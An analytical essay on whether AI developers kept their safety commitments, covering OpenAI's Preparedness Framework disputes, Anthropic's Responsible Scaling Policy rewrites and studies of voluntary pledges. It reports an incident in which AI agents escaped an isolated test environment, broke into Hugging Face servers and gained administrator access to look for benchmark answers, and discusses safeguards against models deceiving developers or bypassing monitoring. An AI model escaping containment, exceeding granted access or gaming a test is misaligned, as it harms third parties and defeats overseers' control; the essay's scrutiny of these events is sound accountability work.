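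*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, reports Baker's more hopeful argument that the problem may be manageable if agreements focus on things inspectors can count, such as chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as already deployable, though labour-intensive. The most demanding kind of audit, with short-notice visits and monitoring designed to catch active deception, is not yet feasible.

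Counting chips would help check a limit on the size of training runs, but it would not show whether a developer gave a testing team enough time with a model, or whether an analyst used one to build a profile of an American. The "adequate" standard also fits such promises badly, because it tolerates small violations. A company that promises to submit its next model for testing breaks that promise completely if it releases the model without submitting it.

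Neither superpower could impose an answer in the Standing Consultative Commission, but the parties to an AI commitment are rarely equals. The Pentagon could cut Anthropic off and designate it a supply-chain risk while the two were still arguing over wording. In Britain the companies have the upper hand, because the AI Security Institute depends on their goodwill. A forum for questions could still be valuable in both countries, but the weaker side might not dare to raise the important ones.

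Research on verifying AI agreements between states has concentrated on how to gather evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification mechanisms as tools that give one party more confidence that the other is following "the agreed-upon rules", and leaves collective decision-making out of its scope. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, mainly covers how to combine mechanisms so that they make up for each other's weaknesses. Both papers are useful when the rules are clear, as in the INF dispute, but less useful when the meaning of the rules is disputed, as with the ABM Treaty.

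*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, deals with disputed terms more directly. Any party could raise concerns about "ambiguous situations" as well as suspected violations. An executive council could then have technical experts compile documents, hold closed sessions and recommend a solution. Remedies include extra monitoring and giving up AI hardware. The drafters took much of this from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they acknowledge that the pace of AI makes it hard to determine violations in a reasonable time. The Krasnoyarsk radar was still standing when the Soviet Union admitted, after six years, what it was, but a disputed AI model may be out of date within months.

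## Did OpenAI's safety framework require extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex?

OpenAI's safety framework is public, unlike its full contract with the Pentagon. The company faced two disputes about the framework in 2026. In February, critics said it had released a coding model without safeguards the framework required. In July, they said models that had broken into another company's systems were dangerous enough to trigger a promise to halt development.

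### The February dispute

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was in force when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. It tracks three kinds of dangerous capability, including cybersecurity, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets".

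GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI launched as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that this meant "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, objected that OpenAI appeared to have left out safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the framework required these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The dispute mattered legally because California's SB 53 had required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January.

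The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. Both sides relied on the same table row in the framework, condensed here.

| Column | Entry for High cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| Associated risk | More and larger cyberattacks. Also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that can bypass sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk |
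| Safeguards | Security controls; safeguards against misuse "for external deployment"; safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment"; work on cyberdefence |

### What the words support

The ordinary meaning of the safeguards entry favours the Midas Project. The entry requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, which presumably means wide use by OpenAI's own staff, and does not mention autonomy. The drafters limited two of the safeguards to particular kinds of deployment, so they could have added a condition about autonomy there too. Instead, they put the phrase "in conjunction with" in the column that describes the danger.

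OpenAI's best argument comes from the structure of the table. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard presumably addresses a risk in the column beside it. Safeguards against misalignment address the second risk, which involves long-range autonomy. On this reading, a model without such autonomy does not pose that risk and does not need those safeguards.

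Other parts of the framework make this reading harder to accept. An appendix lists five claims that OpenAI could use to show that it has dealt with misalignment. The first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", and the suggested evidence is tests showing that the model cannot act autonomously. It would be odd for a lack of autonomy to be one way to meet the requirement if the requirement applied only to autonomous models. A second table proposes a misalignment report for any model with long-range autonomy that is High in any tracked category. The cybersecurity row would add little to this if it also applied only to autonomous models, although the second table lists only "potential" responses. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in the Qatar case.

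The two readings differ in what OpenAI had to prove. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could rely on the model's lack of autonomy only if it demonstrated this in a report to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. On OpenAI's reading, it didn't have to produce that report unless it concluded that the model was autonomous. It was poorly placed to reach that conclusion. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy", and it relied instead on proxies such as the TerminalBench benchmark.

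The published evidence on autonomy was mixed. In tests on simulated networks, OpenAI found that the model kept making progress through attacks with many steps, "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". American government testers saw it produce new results after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks run by the security company Irregular. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have evidence of the long-range autonomy that sabotage would require. Yet OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. If OpenAI had applied the same standard to autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

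The purpose of the safeguards supports OpenAI's position somewhat more. They are meant to stop a model from escaping monitoring and causing harm, and a model that cannot work for long without a human is less likely to do either. It therefore makes sense to require the safeguards only for models with enough autonomy. This makes less sense when nobody can measure autonomy well, because OpenAI may not find out that it needs the safeguards until after they should have been in place.

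Earlier versions of the framework do little to settle the question. The first version, from 2023, had one sentence on alignment, which applied only to Critical risk. Version 2 also covered alignment for models that are High in cybersecurity, but this change does not show whether those models must also be autonomous for the safeguards to be required. Version 2 also made long-range autonomy a "research category", because OpenAI thought the threat model for it was too immature for full tracking. It would be slightly strange to make a required safeguard depend on a capability that the company was not yet ready to fully track.

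The framework was ambiguous, though some critics denied it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The best evidence against them comes from another critic, Zach Stein-Perlman, who reviewed version 2 in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* when it was published in April 2025, ten months before the dispute. He wrote that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards, which matches the Midas Project's reading, but added in a footnote that they might also depend on long-range autonomy: "it's not clear". He considered OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety", so he had no wish to give it an excuse.

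### Should a clarification issued with the product count?

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said its "intended meaning" was that the extra safeguards are required only when High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy occur together. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

Two arguments favor accepting this. OpenAI wrote the framework alone, so there is no other party's understanding to weigh against its own. A company's promises might also be read narrowly, as the court in *Nuclear Tests* recommended for states' promises. But that court judged intention by public words and the circumstances in which they were said, and readers of the framework had only the published text.

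The timing also counts against the clarification. OpenAI published it in the document that accompanied the release, when the stricter reading would have meant delaying the model or admitting a breach. OpenAI had had time to fix the wording, since it had predicted in the November 2025 system card for *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* that its models would cross the High threshold in cybersecurity "in the near future". The framework also has a procedure for changes, which starts with a review by the Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI did not present the clarification as an amendment.

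The note shows how OpenAI will read its framework for later models, but it is weak evidence of what the framework required in February. A draft or email from early 2025 that tied the safeguards to autonomy would be much stronger evidence, and OpenAI would have it if one exists.

If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI's account suggests that it did not meet the framework's requirements. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but only by reviewing that use afterwards. It conceded that this did not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report". Its remaining defence would be that it had established that the model lacked autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that proxy tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, supported that view. Outsiders cannot see what the group read, so they cannot tell whether it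 amounted to the report that the framework describes.

Even on the stricter reading, the framework may not have required much. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) analysed which actions it requires and which it only encourages or allows, and they state their conclusion in their paper's title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. The framework describes its example safeguards as illustrative and lets the chief executive accept any remaining risk.

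### Does caution trigger the same duties as a finding?

OpenAI said it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it had no definitive evidence either way, but it never said that the model was High. This raises a separate question of whether the framework's safeguard requirements for High models apply to a model that is only treated as High. That question would remain even if everyone agreed about autonomy.

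Read literally, the framework requires its safeguards for systems that "reach High capability". For a system that "appears likely to cross" a threshold, OpenAI promises only to "start to work on safeguards". The company could have argued that caution required only that much, and its system card does describe work to strengthen its internal safeguards. But its published defence relied instead on an argument about autonomy.

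OpenAI's other statements suggest that a model treated as High capability out of caution is subject to all the same requirements as one known to be High. When OpenAI announced that it was activating the "associated safeguards," it made no exceptions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written for legal compliance, describes the same practice as treating models "as crossing a capability threshold" when the company cannot rule out that they do.

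There is also a practical reason to apply the same duties whether OpenAI treats a model as High by precaution or definitely finds that it is High. OpenAI wrote that excellent results on all three of its cybersecurity benchmarks were necessary but not sufficient for a model to be High. If only a definite finding counted, a model could pass every test and the duties might never begin. A company may hesitate to be cautious if caution brings burdensome obligations, which is a good reason to write a lighter set of precautionary duties into the framework. If the framework has no such set, a reader who learns that OpenAI is treating a model as High should be able to assume that the High safeguards apply.

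The framework's text is ambiguous, but the Midas Project's reading fits the public documents better. A careful outsider could have concluded this in February, but to establish a breach they would have needed the Safety Advisory Group's papers, the results of the autonomy tests, and a record of how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model.

### Did the Hugging Face models reach "Critical"?

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a difficult test of hacking ability, on several models with many of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents (copies of a model working on tasks with software tools) escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July. An unreleased research model was responsible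 for most of the activity, and the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

Under the framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human involved. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and execute "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. For a Critical model, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

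Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that several critics thought the break-in met this definition. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the research model had met the criteria. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed on "a plain reading", but noted that the phrase "all severity levels" might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives control of an operating system's core. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, but said it would publish a technical report after a review.

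That report, which OpenAI published on 26 August, supplies most of the facts needed to test the definition.

| Part of the definition | Known facts | What is still arguable |
|---|---|---|
| No human intervention, or only a high-level goal | No human directed the attack; the agents were trying to solve a benchmark | The test itself prompted them to attempt advanced exploits |
| Zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" | Agents found several, both in software that OpenAI hosted and at Hugging Face | To take over one of OpenAI's own machines, they used a flaw that was already public |
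| "Many hardened real-world critical systems" | They compromised parts of two companies' infrastructure | Whether that is "many", and whether either company's systems are "critical" |
| "Novel strategies" against "hardened targets" | They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained administrator-level access to a cluster | The framework defines neither "novel" nor "hardened" |

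The facts fit the second description better than the first. OpenAI's first account supports the critics on this point, because OpenAI acknowledged in it that advanced models can "discover and exploit novel attack paths in real-world systems".

OpenAI could object that the threshold concerns what a model can do, whereas the break-in was carried out by many agents working together. The agents shared discoveries on an improvised message board, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says amplified their abilities well beyond those of any single agent. But the framework calls for measuring a model with the best available supporting software and treating any one test as a lower bound. If copies of a model can carry out such a break-in together, that seems to count as something the model can do.

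OpenAI has published a capability level for only one of the two models. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. That rating is easier to defend, since Sol's agents mostly reused what others had found. OpenAI's summary of the investigation describes the research model as "highly capable" but gives it no level. OpenAI had promised that its Safety Advisory Group would consider the incident under the framework, but it does not appear to have published the result.

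In the 7 August post, OpenAI also announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in a model called Astra. This does not answer the critics, because Astra was an upcoming model that, according to OpenAI, had no part in exploiting Hugging Face. The technical report adds that another model from Astra's family, with different later training, gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, which does not contradict OpenAI's statement about Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined Astra to be a Critical risk, but OpenAI wrote only that it "may" be.

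### Did OpenAI halt development?

The words "halt further development" do not specify whether OpenAI must stop work only on the dangerous model or also on others like it. If they cover only the research model, OpenAI did roughly what they require. It stopped all training and use of that model and its derivatives on 25 July, 12 days after the break-in ended, but did not say that the framework required this.

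Whether OpenAI should have stopped sooner depends on what it knew. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the part of the technical report that was most awkward for the company. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and they advised that it did not need to be stopped. Nobody outside the company could have known this in July, when the argument about the threshold began.

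OpenAI's response to Astra is harder to reconcile with the framework's text. On 7 August it paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. These were substantial measures, but some training and testing of Astra continued.

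That was consistent with the framework if Astra was not Critical, or if the new controls met the framework's standard for Critical models. OpenAI claimed neither in its two August posts. In February it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out. In August it said, in the same words, that it could not rule out Critical, and it adopted a partial pause. The 2025 framework also said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August.

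The July incident also revived the February dispute. Johnston told Nolan that the model that hacked Hugging Face "clearly has long-range autonomy", so OpenAI could no longer use its earlier reason for omitting misalignment safeguards. He was probably right about the autonomy, since the agents had pursued an attack for days without direction. But the safeguards apply to "large-scale internal deployment", and only a small number of staff used the research model. OpenAI could also argue that a test is not a deployment. It would be harder for OpenAI to defend its handling of GPT-5.6 Sol, because it was already treating that model as High. To judge that case, outsiders would need to know how autonomous OpenAI thought Sol was, how widely its staff used it and what safeguards they used it with.

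No regulator appears to have published a finding on either dispute by early December 2026. In February, the California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the state's reporting duty did not cover the July break-in. OpenAI said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities but did not say what came of it.

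Based on the public record, the research model plausibly met the second description of Critical. OpenAI shut the model down without publicly saying whether it did. The Safety Advisory Group's assessments of the research model and of Astra, with their dates, could help clarify this, as could any Critical standard OpenAI had written by the time work on Astra resumed.

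## Is a developer bound by a commitment it can rewrite?

In February 2026 OpenAI responded to critics by explaining what its framework had meant. Later that month Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and removed a promise to pause that dated from 2023. Anthropic keeps dated copies of the policy on its website, so anyone can check whether the wording changed. The dispute in Anthropic's case is about whether a company can change, on its own, a promise it made to the public.

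### What the versions promised

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and attached security and deployment measures to each level. Anthropic committed to pause the scaling of its models, delay their release, or both if it could not keep up with those measures. It would test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. The tests were meant to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, so a model that narrowly avoided triggering one test would be tested again before it reached that point. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop training.

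Anthropic was slightly vaguer in the announcement, where it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". But in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it told the British government that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* shows that outside researchers also read it as a commitment.

| Version | Wording | When it applied |
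|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Whenever scaling outran Anthropic's ability to follow its safety procedures |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards; "we will pause training" | The pause applied if a model in training matched one that needed ASL-3 security, and that security was not ready |
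| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | The same "public commitment" | Unless safeguards kept risks acceptable |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Only if Anthropic had a clear lead with a highly capable model, or all competitors with such models had strong safeguards |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same, plus "would strongly consider pausing" | The addition covers all other cases, at Anthropic's discretion |

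Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the pause but added alternatives. If ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. It expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model or delete its weights.

Anthropic kept the general promise in both 2025 versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2.1 and 2.2, but loosened another commitment in each. In version 2.1 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, although it also added a new threshold for weapons development. In version 2.2 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop.

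Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following [...] unilaterally". It still makes two conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is roughly the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for.

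Most of the new duties concern disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it is going ahead despite the risks. An outside reviewer must assess the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted it significantly. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

### Anthropic's reasons

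Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one stops to improve its safeguards while others carry on with weak ones, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) added that governments had moved slowly and that it might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

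Anthropic also said that its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's spirit. That is a fair concern, because outsiders would have found a weak definition harder to notice than an open rewrite.

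In a statement to Business Insider, relayed by Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Competition is the reason that matters most here, because unclear test results justify better thresholds more than they justify dropping the pause. But Anthropic had already considered competition in 2023, when it wrote in a footnote to version 1.0 that if other companies' language models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." Anthropic may have been right to change its mind, but it can't say it didn't foresee the problem.

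### The critics and the reply

thezvi's post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the rewrite as a matter of trust. It says Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. It also notes that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments and thinks the strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake. Even if he is right, the change is a reason to put less weight on the next promise, since a later policy chief may disagree with that one too.

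The broadest criticism came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of taking advantage of a reputation for safety after it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the signatories as a rare coalition. They include Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for work on contract theory. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reports that Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development, also signed. Some signatories, such as xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, have competing interests. Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026) reports more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

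"Weakened" accurately describes what happened to the promise to pause. "Quietly" is only partly fair, because Anthropic published the new policy with a long explanation and acknowledged in its introduction that the approach had changed. But the announcement never mentions pausing, and the change log inside the policy covers the whole rewrite in two sentences, one of which links to the announcement. Someone who read only the announcement and the change log would learn that Anthropic had restructured its policy, but not that it had withdrawn the promise it once called perhaps the most notable.

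Anthropic does not appear to have published a point-by-point answer to the statement. The closest it came to a reply was *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which its chief executive published twelve days later. Amodei conceded "many mistakes" but argued that Anthropic's record validated its strategy, and said the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also announced voluntary steps, including, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve future AI. The company may lengthen the wait over time.

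Press accounts differ on the other main step. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described a delay in training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in general releases. These are different commitments, since a company can stop releasing models and keep training them.

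According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one lab would only change who leads, and that a credible slowdown needed several labs able to verify that the others had stopped. By November it was slowing down in some ways on its own. These positions are consistent, because a company can do something it refuses to promise. But Amodei wrote that Anthropic still hoped to "formalize" these steps, so outsiders had less assurance that the steps would last than the 2023 text had given them about a pause.

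### Did Anthropic promise not to advance the frontier?

Anthropic's published text offers little support for some critics' belief that it broke an older promise not to push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2023 Anthropic said it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. That policy covered publishing research and did not rule out releasing the best model on the market. In a footnote to its September 2023 announcement, Anthropic called work with frontier models "an essential ingredient" in finding ways to reduce risk. A year later, in version 2.0, it wrote of addressing risks "as we push the boundaries of AI capability".

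The evidence for a promise comes from private conversations. After Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024 and presented it as better than its rivals' models, several people recalled assurances that the company would not release such a model. One of them, the early investor Dustin Moskovitz, said Amodei had told him that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. An investor has little reason to invent this. But no notes of the conversation are public, and it is unclear whether a model only slightly ahead of its rivals would "meaningfully" advance the frontier.

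Anthropic has since defended its position at the frontier, but its statements don't settle what Amodei said. In his November essay he wrote that the company's good example has more influence if it leads, and admitted that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Even a flat denial would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the conversation never happened or that Amodei had described a plan rather than a promise. It seems likely that some people came away believing Anthropic had made a commitment, but the public evidence does not establish one. Private assurances also have no version history, so a company can drop one without leaving a record.

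### When is a revision a breach?

A company that can rewrite its promise at any time is still bound not to break it in secret. Anthropic had to follow its policy until it published a new one. If it had trained a model past a threshold without the required safeguards and changed the text afterwards, that would have been a breach, even if it could have changed the text the day before.

Version 1.0 clearly allowed amendments, which the board could approve after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that helps to oversee Anthropic. But Anthropic also told readers to expect mostly incremental updates. The only "substantial loosening" it described was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe, and in consultation with governments. A reader could reasonably conclude that ordinary competition would not justify such a loosening. In 2024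 Anthropic adopted a broader exception for competitors, so version 3.0 is easier to defend as a change to the 2025 text than as a change to the original promise. A series of revisions can add up to a change that readers would not have accepted all at once.

The timing of the notice helps Anthropic more, because on the public evidence no model had reached a point at which the old policy required a pause. However, in version 2.0 Anthropic had promised to update the public text "before any changes take effect" and to record any differences in a change log. It dated both the announcement and the new policy 24 February, which gave outsiders no time to object. The log barely described the differences. In version 3.0, Anthropic also loosened the notice rule so it can publish a change on the day it takes effect.

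A revision is more suspicious if it loosens a duty that is about to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said in the update log on its website that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to treat a model as over a threshold if it could not show that the model was below it, so the duty attached to this threshold might soon have applied. Anthropic would first have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models, and it had already published a report on sabotage risk for Opus 4.6. It would have had to pause only if it could not meet the requirements. The rewrite therefore removed a duty that probably would not have stopped training that month.

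The exclusion of insiders in May 2025 is a smaller but clearer example, because Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that attackers were more likely to get around its safeguards by manipulating the model's inputs. This may be right, but a company that changes a standard just as it has to meet that standard should expect people to wonder whether it made the change to fit its defences.

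A revision is also harder to justify when others have relied on the commitment. Anthropic had promoted the pause to the British government, and it wrote in version 2.0 that the policy helped satisfy the commitments it had made to the White House and at the Seoul summit. In the Seoul text, developers promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Anthropic cannot rewrite that text alone, though it can still change its own thresholds.

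Employees may have relied on the policy too. Amodei wrote that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Anyone who turned down another job because Anthropic promised to pause relied on that promise. Whether reliance creates a legal claim is a separate question. People who bought shares in November 2026 did so after the change, whatever was in the prospectus.

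This evidence suggests that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause without breaching it. The criticism still has merit, because the promise was most valuable as an assurance about how Anthropic would behave under competitive pressure, and Anthropic cited that pressure when withdrawing it. The clearest shortfall was procedural, since Anthropic had promised to log any differences and did not list them.

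A company can also loosen a duty by redefining what triggers it. Anthropic's promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, and it has revised the definition of that term more than once since February. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the term covers models that could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or that help to double the pace of AI progress. Suppose annual progress would have slowed from a ninefold gain to a threefold one, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. Two years at threefold equal one at ninefold, so the tools have doubled what the pace would have been. Under the July text this does not count as doubling, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect a runaway acceleration, which is sensible, but someone who checked only the wording on delays would miss the change.

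### If a rival moves first

Some frameworks say in advance that a developer may weaken its safeguards in response to competitors. In a footnote to version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar clause, under which OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and must say publicly that it is adjusting its requirements.

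A developer that uses such a clause is not revising its commitment, since readers could see the condition from the start. But the developer decides whether its rival's safeguards are good enough, usually without seeing them. If every company has a clause like this, one careless release can loosen all their promises. Anthropic warned that developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace if careful ones paused alone, and these clauses can have a similar result. Version 3.0 goes further than the footnote did, because Anthropic no longer needs to show that a rival has moved first. Instead, someone who wants Anthropic to delay has to show that it is clearly ahead or that its competitors are safe.

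### How outsiders notice a change

The simplest way to see what changed is to put two versions side by side. Anthropic's update log links to marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Outsiders have to make their own for those three, which include the largest rewrite. They should read the changes before the company's description of them. In its update log, Anthropic said that neither of its two main changes in version 3.1 significantly altered the policy's substance, but in the change log inside the policy, it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the research threshold.

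Searching for a keyword is faster but can mislead. "Pause" and "pausing" appear in both the first version and version 3.4, though Anthropic went from committing to a pause to saying it would consider one. Commitments also move between documents. Many of Anthropic's plans are now in its roadmap, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the old wording of goals that Anthropic has completed or meaningfully modified. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report.

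All of these records depend on the company. Independent copies, such as the one Longterm Wiki saved of Anthropic's policy page on 20 March 2026, are a useful check because they can show that a company later changed a page without saying so. However, they miss anything added and then removed between two copies. Public trackers can also fall behind. In June 2026, four months after the rewrite, AGORA's database entry *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* still described the October 2024 version.

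None of these methods detects a change in practice when the policy's text stays the same. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the tasks in one of its autonomy tests without updating the policy, although the policy arguably required an update. It also disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late. Outsiders learned of both because Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and published the results. Employees might notice such things sooner, but since July 2026 Anthropic has had to show its fully unredacted Risk Reports to only 200 of them. The earlier rule covered all staff with regular clearance.

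## How often are voluntary pledges kept, and how is that measured?

The disputes over OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks each concern one company and a handful of clauses. Measuring how often developers keep their promises in general requires checking many companies against the same text. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked 16 companies against the pledges that the Biden administration began collecting in 2023. They tested whether each company had published evidence of keeping its pledges. The companies passed 53.3% of the tests on average, which doesn't mean that they kept about half their promises, since the tests covered only published evidence.

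### Eight pledges and 30 tests

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments in three pages. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. In September the White House announced eight more signatories: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024. The text rarely specifies how much a company must do to meet a commitment. For example, companies "commit generally" to protecting children, without naming the harms.

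Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage in the text. They searched for documents that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They considered this fairer because each company could control its own score by deciding what to publish. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

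Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. That is about halfway between perfect agreement and the 50% expected from two people tossing coins, though the paper calls it substantial agreement. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the pledges, and the whole team settled the scores on which the two had differed.

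| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities and flaws (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Keep model weights secure | 3 | 23% |
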